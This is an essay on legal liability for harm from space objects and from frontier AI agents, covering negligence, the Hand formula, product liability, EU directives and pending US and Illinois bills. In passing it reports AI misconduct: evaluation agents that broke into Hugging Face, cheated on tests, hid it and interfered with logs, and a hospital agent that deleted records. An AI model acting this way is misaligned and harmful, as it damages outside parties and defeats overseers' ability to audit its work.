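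The worst accident in orbit happened on 10 February 2009, when Iridium 33, a working American communications satellite, collided with Cosmos 2251, a dead Russian one, about 790 kilometres above Siberia. The collision destroyed both and created roughly 2,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. Neither country made a public claim under the Convention.

Either government would have had to prove fault. Russia could have argued that its satellite, Cosmos 2251, could not steer, while the American satellite, Iridium 33, could have moved out of the way. The United States could have argued that Russia had left a dead satellite in a busy orbit. Lee and Sproule cite a German article arguing that it is negligent to leave debris in geostationary orbit, far above the Earth, because operators can remove satellites from there at negligible cost. Cosmos 2251 was much lower, and no binding rule required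 Russia to remove it. Russia had also launched Iridium 33 for its American owner, so it was arguably a launching State for both satellites. Both governments would have found it unattractive to sue over one commercial satellite when the result was so uncertain.

In March 2024 a piece of metal weighing about 700 grams went through the roof of a house in Naples, Florida. It came from a pallet of old batteries that NASA had released from the International Space Station three years earlier. The family asked NASA for more than $80,000 under American law. They could not use the Convention against the United States because it does not cover harm to a launching State's own nationals. If the metal had hit a house in the Bahamas, the United States would have been absolutely liable. Japan had carried the pallet to the station, so the United States could arguably have claimed against Japan on the family's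 behalf, but it had little reason to ask an ally to pay for an accident with NASA's equipment.

Several falls in 2025 involved SpaceX, a private American company. In January, a Starship rocket broke up during a test flight and dropped debris on the Turks and Caicos Islands, a British territory, where the only reported damage was to a car. In February, parts of a Falcon 9 rocket landed near Poznań in Poland without hurting anyone. In June, Mexico's president said the government was considering legal action over Starship debris and possible pollution on its side of the border. A pollution claim would raise Haanappel's question again. If the debris came from a rocket that exploded during a ground test, it is also unclear whether the test would count as an attempted launch.

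None of these incidents had led to a public claim under the Convention by the end of 2025. The one contrary account of the wider record is in *Liability for damage caused by space objects*, an arbitration journal article which reports that states have applied the Convention in several cases, only a handful of which became public. It dates the Convention to 1963, nine years too early, so its statement is weak evidence. Unpublished claims are still possible, because governments can settle quietly.

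### Compensation and deterrence

Cosmos 954 was close to an ideal case for a claimant. Everyone knew whose satellite it was, the defendant could easily pay, and the victim was a government that could bring its own claim. Canada still waited more than three years and received half of what it asked for. It seems unlikely that a claim with disputed evidence would do better, or that one brought on behalf of a private citizen would be settled faster.

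The Soviet Union nevertheless paid a NATO country during the Cold War without a tribunal ordering it to. Absolute liability probably helped, because Canada did not have to find out why the satellite had failed. But the Soviet Union had other reasons to settle. It wanted to keep flying reactors in space, and after the crash the United States, Canada and several European countries called for restrictions on them. Paying might have helped to calm that dispute even if no treaty had required it.

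The small number of claims is weak evidence about how well the Convention compensates people, because an incident can fail to produce a claim for many reasons. There may be no damage, as with Skylab, or no practical way to show fault, as with Iridium 33. The victim's nationality may rule out a claim. Governments that launch satellites may also hesitate to press claims that others could one day bring against them. Schwartz and Berlin similarly argue that, for harmless debris, countries that expose each other to equal risks may do better to bear their own losses than to pay for litigation, though this does not help a country that launches nothing.

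The best evidence on deterrence is the Soviet Union's conduct after the crash. Pietkiewicz reports that engineers added a system to separate the reactor's core from its container, so the fuel would break into tiny particles on re-entry. Flights resumed in April 1980, a year before the Soviet Union paid Canada. When Cosmos 1402 failed in December 1982, the new system worked, and American monitors recorded only a slight rise in radiation over the Atlantic. The Soviet Union suspended launches again, resumed them in 1984 and abandoned the programme only after another satellite nearly came down in 1988.

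The Soviet Union became more careful, but it is hard to give liability much of the credit. Pietkiewicz attributes the redesign to the accident and the international scandal that followed, and the end of the programme to political pressure and the reactors' disappointing performance. The C$3 million bill was probably trivial compared with the cost of a fleet of nuclear-powered satellites. Soviet planners may have worried about a much larger bill if a satellite crashed in a city, but nothing in the published record shows that they did.

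The scarcity of serious accidents on the ground does not settle the matter either. Oceans cover about 71% of the Earth, and much of the land is nearly empty, so even a careless operator's debris would usually hit nothing. The main spacefaring countries have all joined the Convention, so there is no good comparison group of countries that launch without absolute liability. No government has yet faced a claim large enough to make it tempting to refuse payment. The Soviet Union could afford to pay C$3 million, but a state facing a claim for billions would have much more to gain from treating a commission's award as only a recommendation.

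## Fault: what a victim must prove against an AI developer

Canada recovered money for Cosmos 954 without showing why the satellite had failed. In the United States, a stranger harmed by an AI agent usually has to show what the developer did wrong, because negligence is the default rule for risky activities. Negligence is part of the common law, which judges develop case by case and legislatures can change. Ramakrishnan expects this body of law to be the main way frontier AI is governed until regulation before release becomes much stronger.

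The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online, illustrates what a negligence claim would involve if the company itself sued OpenAI. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports testimony from Chris Painter, the president of the evaluation group METR, that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. The agents also found ways to cheat on the tests and spent days trying to hide it. A legal advocacy group sued OpenAI in September 2026 under California's computer-access law, seeking an injunction rather than damages. OpenAI says that suit has no merit.

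### Duty and foreseeability

Hugging Face would not need a contract with OpenAI, because the general duty of care extends to strangers, who are in one respect better placed than customers. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that software companies offer their products "as-is" and disclaim all liability in long user agreements. Those terms can defeat a customer's claim, but they do not ordinarily bind someone who never agreed to them.

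The victim must also prove that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, but not the exact way it happened. OpenAI had thousands of agents working on hacking tasks, so it would struggle to argue that an attack on an outside computer was unforeseeable, even if nobody expected a message board to be involved. A developer of office assistants would have a stronger argument if its agent did something no model had done before.

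That argument gets weaker with every published accident. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, told the senators that recent incidents were "warning shots", and a court could treat them that way too. But Senator Andy Kim worried at the same hearing that many incidents may never become public. A developer can be liable for ignoring an accident it knew or should have known about, but probably not for ignoring one that a competitor kept secret.

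### Where a court would find the standard

Reasonable care is the care a reasonable person would have taken in the defendant's position. Hyperdimensional notes that lawyers have struggled to build negligence cases against software developers because it is hard to say what the standard of care is.

Courts often start with what others in the industry do. A company that skips a test its competitors all run will have trouble explaining why. But following industry practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that radio reports would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held these owners liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. This principle is especially important for frontier AI because only a handful of companies train the most capable models,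 and they would be setting their own standard if courts deferred to industry practice.

Companies' published promises are another source. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on incident reporting and on safety frameworks, which are developers' published plans for managing serious risks. Illinois passed its law most recently, and JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that the governor signed it in July. The bill, SB 315, also required outside auditors to check whether companies follow their frameworks, according to a passage from the newsletter Transformer that Miller quotes in *It’s just a bill* (2026). Voluntary commitments may also count. AI executives signed several at the White House on 29 September 2026, and Roll Call's *Senators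 debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that these commitments included "layers of controls and audits".

A developer that breaks its own framework gives the claimant useful evidence, although a court can still find that the company behaved reasonably. However, if courts hold companies to their promises, cautious lawyers will advise them to promise less.

In many American states, violating a safety law counts as a breach of the duty of care if the legislature meant the law to prevent the kind of accident that occurred. More generally, regulatory rules and industry standards can "powerfully influence" tort decisions, according to Lawfare. But a law that requires a developer to write and follow a safety plan leaves open how good the plan has to be.

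### The Hand formula

Where there is no settled practice or statute, a court has to weigh the precaution itself. Judge Learned Hand, who also wrote the *T.J. Hooper* opinion, described how in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was away. Hand reasoned that whether the owner should have kept someone on board depended on three things: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P), and the loss an accident would cause (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

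B < P × L

Few safety tests catch every problem, so for a test the right-hand side should be the expected loss that the test would prevent.

Suppose the developer of the hospital agent that deleted the records it was meant to tidy could have spent $2 million testing how its agents handle irreversible commands. Without the test, there was a 5% chance that the model would cause serious deletions with total losses of $100 million, so the expected loss was $5 million. If the test had a 60% chance of finding the flaw and leading to a fix, it would have prevented $3 million of expected loss for $2 million, and the developer was negligent to skip it.

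Small changes in these invented figures reverse the result.

| Assumption | Cost of the test | Expected loss prevented | Negligent to skip it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $2 million | $3 million | Yes |
| The chance of serious deletions is 3%, not 5% | $2 million | $1.8 million | No |
| The court ignores $60 million of hospitals' lost income | $2 million | $1.2 million | No |
| The test also delays release, at a cost of another $2 million | $4 million | $3 million | No |

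The verdict depends on whether the probability was above or below about 3.3%, and nobody can estimate the behaviour of a new model that precisely. Hand himself wrote in a 1949 case, *Moisan v. Loftus*, that attempts to quantify these factors were illusory and useful mainly for showing which factor mattered most. Judges usually ask juries whether the defendant acted reasonably, without giving them an equation.

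Catastrophes make the problem worse. A one-in-100,000 chance of a trillion-dollar loss has an expected cost of $10 million, while a one-in-1,000 chance has an expected cost of $1 billion. Competent experts could disagree about AI risk by at least that factor of 100. A jury could then find almost any level of spending on safety reasonable or unreasonable.

### Evidence inside the company

The claimant also has to find out what the developer did, but the test results, internal warnings and release decisions are in the company's files. American courts let claimants demand these documents through discovery, but only after they file a complaint with enough facts to make negligence plausible. The Hugging Face break-in was the subject of a Senate hearing, so a lawyer would have plenty of facts to cite. The patient whose allergy record disappeared might know only that it is gone, which may not be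 enough to support a complaint.

Discovery also depends on good records. Painter testified that the agents in the OpenAI evaluation tried to interfere with logs and disguise how they had completed their tasks. Hobbhahn said that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in a form that was not entirely English and that humans could not fully understand. A court may still be able to establish how carefully the developer tested its model, but it will have a harder time establishing what better testing would have revealed.

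The doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") sometimes helps victims prove negligence. In the classic English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by. The court inferred negligence because barrels do not normally fall out of windows when people are careful. The doctrine traditionally also requires that the defendant controlled whatever caused the accident. Control would be easy to show in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI was running the agents itself. It would be harder to show against the developer in the hospital case, because the hospital had set up its own agent and given it permissions. Carelessness is harder to infer in both cases, because AI agents can still misbehave after their developers have taken all the usual precautions.

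### Arguments for fault

Fault liability rewards a developer for taking care. If the law requires the $2 million test and the developer runs it properly, the developer does not pay for accidents that happen anyway. Careful firms are also spared from paying for everything that goes wrong with a general-purpose product, including accidents they could not reasonably have prevented. Supporters can add that such a product brings large benefits to people who never pay its developer, so the developer should not bear all the costs.

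Negligence can also adapt without new legislation. Nobody in 2020 could have written a sensible statute on containing 10,000 cooperating agents. After an accident, a judge can hear from experts on both sides and decide only what the case requires, leaving later courts to refine the rule. Legislatures that act early may regulate the wrong thing and then struggle to change course. Ramakrishnan also begins his defence of negligence, which he calls qualified, with its breadth and flexibility.

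In a negligence case, unlike in a no-fault case, the court has to examine what the company knew and which precautions it rejected, and other developers can learn from the result. But most lawsuits settle, often confidentially, so the public may never see that information.

In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, a 2024 essay, Bryan Choi, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues that negligence focuses on the people who build and manage AI systems, while much other regulation focuses on the technology. He also points out that how courts classify those people matters. If they are ordinary employees, their employer is liable for their carelessness at work, but if they are professionals, like doctors, they might need their own malpractice insurance.

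### Arguments against fault

The common law is flexible, but it is slow to set standards. A court sets a standard only after someone has been hurt, has sued and has refused to settle, and an appeal can add years. By then the developer may have replaced the model several times. The victims in the first cases take the greatest risk, because they have to sue before anyone knows what the standard is.

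Reasonable care today may also be too little to prevent serious harm. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, quotes Hobbhahn as saying that AI capabilities are outpacing breakthroughs in alignment science, the study of how to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. If he is right, a developer could use the best available methods and still release a dangerous agent. The developer would have a good defence to negligence, and strangers harmed by the agent would bear the losses.

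In principle, a court could find that the company should not have released the model at all. Under the Hand formula, B would be the lost benefits of release and P × L the expected harm. In practice, a claimant would have to litigate the risks and benefits of the whole model, including its value to millions of users, and judges are reluctant to second-guess release decisions. Claimants therefore tend to look for a missing test or an inadequate warning. Weil regards this narrow focus on particular precautions as one of negligence law's main weaknesses for AI. It seems to be the most serious one for catastrophic risks, where the decision to train or release a model may matter more than any single precaution.

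Choi himself recommends strict liability for AI in the near term, rather than negligence alone, because AI is still new and society can manage without it. His *AI Malpractice* (2024) considers whether courts should judge AI developers as they judge doctors, by the customs of the profession. Such a standard accepts a range of competent practices, which is useful when experts disagree and society cannot do without the service. Choi thinks conventional software meets those conditions better than AI does. Once experts agree on basic practices for AI, courts could move to ordinary negligence and keep the professional standard for questions that remain a matter of judgment.

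Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, took a similarly mixed position before the Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. According to Roll Call, he praised the common law as "flexible and adaptable enough to apply time-tested liability principles" to new situations. Liu reports that he thought state negligence and product liability claims might already apply to AI companies, along with laws against unfair or deceptive practices. But he wanted lawmakers to consider a strict liability rule for agents that injure or kill people or harm critical infrastructure. LaCasse adds that he suggested amending the main federal anti-hacking statute so that victims could sue developers and deployers over cyberattacks by agents.

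These views are compatible, because a court can apply negligence to an AI agent without new doctrine even if the result may be slow or unpredictable. Ohm told Liu's publication to expect "a lot of confusing case law" and said a clear statute would be better. His division also makes sense given the weaknesses of fault, since strict liability would cover the harms that are worst for victims and negligence would continue to govern the rest.

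### Bills that would keep or raise the fault threshold

Josh Hawley, the Republican senator who chaired the hearing, is sponsoring a bill that would require more proof than negligence does, although his summary of his view, "if you break it, you pay for it", sounds like strict liability. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which the Democrat Chris Murphy is also sponsoring, would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's account of Hawley's announcement. It would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to them. Recklessness generally means knowing about a serious risk and disregarding it. Hugging Face would therefore have to show that OpenAI realised its agents might attack outsiders and went ahead anyway, so it would depend even more heavily on OpenAI's internal documents.

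It is unclear whether the senators have formally introduced the bill. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* on 1 October that they had, but Roll Call the same day and LaCasse a day later described only plans to introduce it. These reports also leave open whether the bill would add a federal claim to existing state law or replace state claims. A victim who cannot prove recklessness could still sue for negligence if the bill only adds a claim, but many victims would be worse off if it replaces state claims.

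A separate Senate proposal would write a "duty of care" into federal law. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. "Duty of care" is a term from negligence law, but a duty that the commerce secretary enforces does not necessarily give an injured person a right to sue.

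Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also override state AI laws. Negligence is mostly state law, so the wording of that provision could matter more to victims than the duty of care. A narrow version would displace only statutes written for AI, such as the Illinois law on safety frameworks, while a broad one could also bar ordinary negligence claims. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, who were leading the talks, had published no text by mid-September. In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) described the bill as the most likely route to action in 2026 but expected it to face difficulties.

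Illinois SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would have gone furthest in protecting developers. It covers models that take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train or cost more than $100 million in computing. A developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before release, would be liable for "critical harms" only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly. It could redact both documents to protect trade secrets. This protection appears to continue even if the developer stops following its protocol after release.

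Besides weapons of mass destruction, the bill's definition of critical harm covers conduct by an AI model "with no meaningful human intervention" that would be a crime if a person did it. The harm must also reach the bill's threshold for catastrophes, which 100 serious injuries would meet. Oddly, a single patient injured by a missing allergy record could still sue for negligence, but if the same model seriously injured a hundred patients through conduct covered by the definition, they might all have to prove recklessness.

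Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reported in April that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that intent or recklessness is an unusual standard for companies doing highly dangerous work. Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible" because it would give companies near-total protection in exchange for meeting a weak requirement.

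OpenAI changed its public position in May. Miller reproduces written testimony in which Caitlin Niedermeyer, speaking for the company, said it did "not support the liability safe harbor" and had backed the bill for other reasons, such as harmonising state and federal standards. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315 instead. SB 3444 has not passed either chamber, and its last action was a return to the Senate's Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the legislative tracking service BillTrack50 (2026).

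By contrast, Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

### Shifting the burden of proof

A legislature can keep fault liability but make victims' cases easier to prove by telling courts to presume a fact in the victim's favour unless the defendant disproves it. A developer with good records can then rebut the presumption and pay nothing, but one that tested badly or kept no records is likely to lose.

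The European Commission proposed this approach in its 2022 AI Liability Directive. The proposal was especially important because courts in many EU countries have much less power than American courts to make defendants hand over documents. It had two main parts.

The first dealt with access to evidence about "high-risk" systems, a category from the EU's AI Act that covers uses such as some medical devices and hiring tools. A claimant who could make a plausible case and had already made reasonable efforts to get the evidence from the defendant could ask a court to order disclosure. If the defendant refused the order, the court would presume that the defendant had breached the relevant duty of care.

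The second part concerned the link between the breach and the system's behaviour. Suppose a European patient proved that a developer had skipped a legally required test. She would normally also have to prove that skipping it led the agent to delete her record. Under the Directive, a court could presume that link if it was reasonably likely in the circumstances. For systems outside the high-risk category, the presumption would apply only if the court thought the link excessively difficult to prove. The patient would still have to show that the deletion caused her injury.

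These rules would have helped victims most when the evidence was hidden inside a company. They would have helped less when the standard of care was uncertain, because a court can't presume that a developer breached a duty until it knows what the duty was. They would not have helped at all when a developer took every required precaution but still released a dangerous agent.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025. According to AI Standard of Care, a website on AI liability, the Commission saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, and the withdrawal was formally confirmed that October. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the decision to a wider campaign to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive.

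The European Parliament discussed the question again on 22 October 2026, and the parties that usually support the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, disagreed. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the Directive back. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member from Sweden, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules. Parts of that Act are not yet in force. It relies mainly on regulation and fines, so it doesn't by itself compensate an injured patient.

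Those who want new rules may not all want the same ones. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability act to cover testing and development, which would matter after accidents like the one at Hugging Face. She also compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, and said that the charger's manufacturer has to pay. The owner of a defective charger can recover damages without proving that anyone was careless. Her comparison therefore supports a stricter rule than the withdrawn Directive, which Agius Saliba wants to revive and which would have kept fault liability.

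## Liability without fault: product rules and ultra-hazardous activity

Two established forms of liability do not require fault. Product liability covers harm from products, such as an exploding charger, but requires proof of a defect. Liability for abnormally dangerous (or "ultra-hazardous") activities, such as blasting, does not require a defect. Lawyers and legislators have proposed applying both to AI.

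The question is pressing in the United States because the Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks think existing liability laws would work better. Legal experts doubt that those laws are strong enough. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to an AI agent. In the same article, Weil warns that current law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

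### Proving a defect

American courts distinguish manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a million. The bottler is liable for the resulting injury no matter how carefully it inspected its bottles, so this part of product liability really is strict.

Most claims against AI developers would concern design or warnings, because every copy of a model is identical. The patient in the hospital example could argue that the agent departed from its intended design when it destroyed an archive it was supposed to tidy. The developer would reply that every copy carries the same small risk of such mistakes, so any defect is in the design.

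Many states judge product designs by the test in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. A design is defective under this test if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and omitting that alternative leaves the product not reasonably safe. The patient would have a good case if the developer could have added a step requiring a human to confirm any deletion of backups. If only a model with better judgment would have prevented the harm, she would have to show that somebody could have built one at a reasonable cost.

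A court decides whether an alternative design was reasonable by comparing its cost with the harm it would have prevented, much as in the Hand formula. The Restatement's drafters acknowledged that their design rule served the same general aims as negligence. The court judges the product instead of the company's conduct, so the patient does not need to find out who knew what before release. But she needs many of the same experts as in a negligence case, and small changes in their estimates could reverse the result. Warning claims are also close to negligence, since most states hold a manufacturer liable only for dangers it knew or should have known about.

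Some states make design claims easier by also treating a product as defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the California Supreme Court's decision in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

Courts can also infer a defect from an obvious malfunction. Lior argued similarly in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that a court may not need the underlying data to find fault if an autonomous car runs a red light. This reasoning fits an agent that deletes an archive it was told to tidy, but not one that makes a plausible decision with terrible consequences. In the second case, the victim would probably have to propose a better design.

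### Whether a chatbot is a product

American product liability developed around physical goods, and judges have hesitated to apply it to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to treat the ideas in a mushroom guide as a product, in a case brought by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on the book.

The leading ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbots, killed himself. On 21 May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the judge thought the app could be a product because Garcia challenged its design rather than what it expressed. The judge also refused to let the defendants appeal immediately,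 as George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and it does not bind other judges.

Axios reports that OpenAI is facing a dozen lawsuits over ChatGPT's alleged part in deaths, mental distress and public nuisance. These cases may produce more authoritative decisions, but they concern conversations, where a product's design is hard to separate from its speech. An agent deleting a database is much less like publishing a book than a chatbot's conversation is, so a court that accepted the reasoning in *Garcia* should find it easier to call the agent a product. The developer could still argue that it provides a service over the internet.

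### The European directive

EU Directive 2024/2853, which replaces a 1985 directive, applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, including software that customers use through the cloud, but not information as such. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not liable as the maker of a defective product for a column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. If a chatbot gave the same advice, lawyers could dispute whether the advice was part of the software or only information.

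Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Victims do not have to describe a better design. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product, its ability to keep learning after release, and any cybersecurity rules that apply to it. The Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that every pacemaker in a group with an abnormally high risk of failure could count as defective. The same reasoning might apply to every copy of an AI model that has an abnormal tendency to delete files.

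The victim still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage. If she can make a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence and present it in an understandable form, with protection for trade secrets.

The court must presume a defect if the developer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, if the product violates a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. It must presume causation if the product was defective and the damage is typical of such a defect.

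A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect or a causal link is likely. The Directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Developers can rebut all these presumptions. They resemble those in the AI Liability Directive that the European Commission withdrew, but here the victim does not have to prove fault.

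A developer still has several defences. It escapes liability if the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market, though it cannot use this defence for defects caused by its own updates or its failure to provide necessary security updates. It also escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge available, so a developer cannot excuse itself by pointing to what its competitors did. Some countries exclude this second defence altogether.

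This defence could matter a lot for frontier AI, because developers may be unable to predict how a new model will behave. If the developer of the hospital's model proved that no known test could have revealed its tendency to delete archives, the patient would lose in most EU countries. She would win if a published test could have revealed it, even if no competitor used that test. The hospital's carelessness would not reduce what she recovers from the developer, but her own carelessness could.

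The hospital could not claim, because the Directive compensates only natural persons. It covers death, physical and medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property, and loss of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes, and any data used professionally, even if it is also used privately. A family could claim for photographs that an agent deleted, but PocketOS, the software company that lost its database, could not claim for that loss.

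The Directive also leaves out accidents during internal testing, because it applies only to products already on the market or in service. OpenAI was still evaluating its agents when they broke into Hugging Face, which, as a company, could not claim under the Directive anyway. The liability act Kim van Sparrentak has called for would address the testing gap by covering testing and development, even though the Directive already covers her example of an exploding charger.

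### American bills on product liability

The AI LEAD Act, which Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would create federal product liability for AI. Individuals, the US Attorney General and state attorneys general could sue developers over defective design, missing warnings, broken express promises and unreasonably dangerous defects, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act*.

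Much of this is close to negligence. Design and warning claims under section 101 of the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025) depend on reasonable care. A claimant can show that a reasonable alternative design existed or, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains, that the design was manifestly unreasonable. The only strict liability claim still requires an unreasonably dangerous defect that was present at deployment.

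The proposed AI LEAD Act would cover any software that uses algorithms or machine learning to make or assist with decisions, not just frontier models, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Deployers could be liable if they misused a system or changed it without permission, but they could ask a court to dismiss them from a case if the developer was available and solvent. Foreign developers would have to appoint someone in the United States to receive lawsuits. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* says the Act would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm occurred before then.

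Besides its model bill on catastrophic harm, the Future of Life Institute has drafted a bill for states called the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. It would declare every frontier model a product, including models that customers use over the internet, and make its developer the manufacturer. A developer that blamed a customer's modifications would have to prove that the customer substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm.

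Its factors for deciding whether a model is defective include whether humans could realistically intervene, whether safety protocols were reasonable, and how thoroughly the developer tested the model before release. A jury in a negligence case would examine much the same things. The duty to keep logs and test results for at least six years is a more important change. If the developer cannot produce them, the court may draw conclusions against it. The hospital's patient might then win an argument about missing safeguards that she would otherwise lose for lack of evidence.

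According to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*, some state legislators propose joint liability for developers and deployers, while others would protect companies that follow recognised risk-management practices.

### From a reservoir to blasting

The rule on abnormally dangerous activities comes from the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir, and they failed to seal some old mine shafts beneath it. In 1860 the water burst through and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had not been careless himself and was not legally responsible for his contractors' mistakes, but the House of Lords still held him liable for the damage. Justice Blackburn had written in the court below that anyone who brings something onto their land that is likely to do mischief if it escapes keeps it there "at his peril".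 The Lords added that the use of the land had to be "non-natural".

English courts have narrowed the rule. Australia's High Court absorbed it into negligence in 1994, so it would not help anyone harmed by an AI agent in Australia. American courts have applied it to activities such as blasting and storing explosives, usually following one of two Restatements.

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977) lists six factors:

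- a high degree of risk of some harm
- a likelihood that the harm will be great
- an inability to eliminate the risk by reasonable care
- how uncommon the activity is
- how inappropriate it is to the place where it happens
- how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

The *Restatement (Third)* has a shorter test. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Under either version, the judge, not the jury, decides whether an activity is abnormally dangerous.

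### Frontier AI and the Restatement factors

The evidence is mixed on the first two factors. Agents have broken into computer systems, but none of the incidents described earlier caused serious injuries. A court could still take into account a small chance of an enormous accident. Under the official comments on the 1977 Restatement, the probability can be comparatively slight if the threatened harm is great enough, and nuclear energy is one of the examples given. It would be difficult to persuade a judge that the chance of an AI catastrophe is more than speculation, though developers' own warnings about their models would help the claimant.

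The most important question is probably whether care can remove the risk. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, and the clean-up cost almost a million dollars. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability, reasoning that negligence was an adequate remedy because careful maintenance could have prevented the leak.

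A developer would make the same argument about permissions, monitoring and secure test environments, which can prevent many accidents. The claimant would reply that these measures control an agent from the outside, and that nobody knows how to train a model that reliably does what its developer intends. Hobbhahn's testimony that capabilities are outpacing alignment science supports this reply. But the 2010 test assumes that everyone, including deployers, takes reasonable care. If the hospital could have prevented the deletion by refusing the agent access to its backups, the case is weak evidence of the risk that remains when everyone is careful.

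In a forum post, Weil rejects the suggestion that he considers advanced AI very unlikely to meet the legal definition of an ultra-hazardous activity. He argues that training and deploying frontier models are clearly not in common usage, because they require enormous computing resources. The remaining question is whether they create a highly significant risk despite reasonable care, which he expects courts to find contentious.

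The argument about common usage is less secure than Weil suggests. According to a comment on the 2010 Restatement, an activity can be in common usage even if very few companies carry it on. A town may have only one electricity company, for example, but its wires reach most people's homes. Frontier models are similar in some ways, since a handful of companies train them and much of the public uses them. Weil could answer that training a new and more capable model is a separate activity from running an established one, and that hardly anyone does such training. This answer is stronger for accidents during development, such as the Hugging Face break-in, than for an office agent that thousands of hospitals use.

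Location has little bearing on software that can act anywhere. Social value is a bigger obstacle to strict liability in states that follow the 1977 Restatement's list of factors. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts were unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they considered AI socially useful. Courts do hold blasters strictly liable, even though blasting is useful for building roads and tunnels. The 2010 Restatement's test does not include value as a separate factor, so Calo's prediction may depend partly on which Restatement a state follows.

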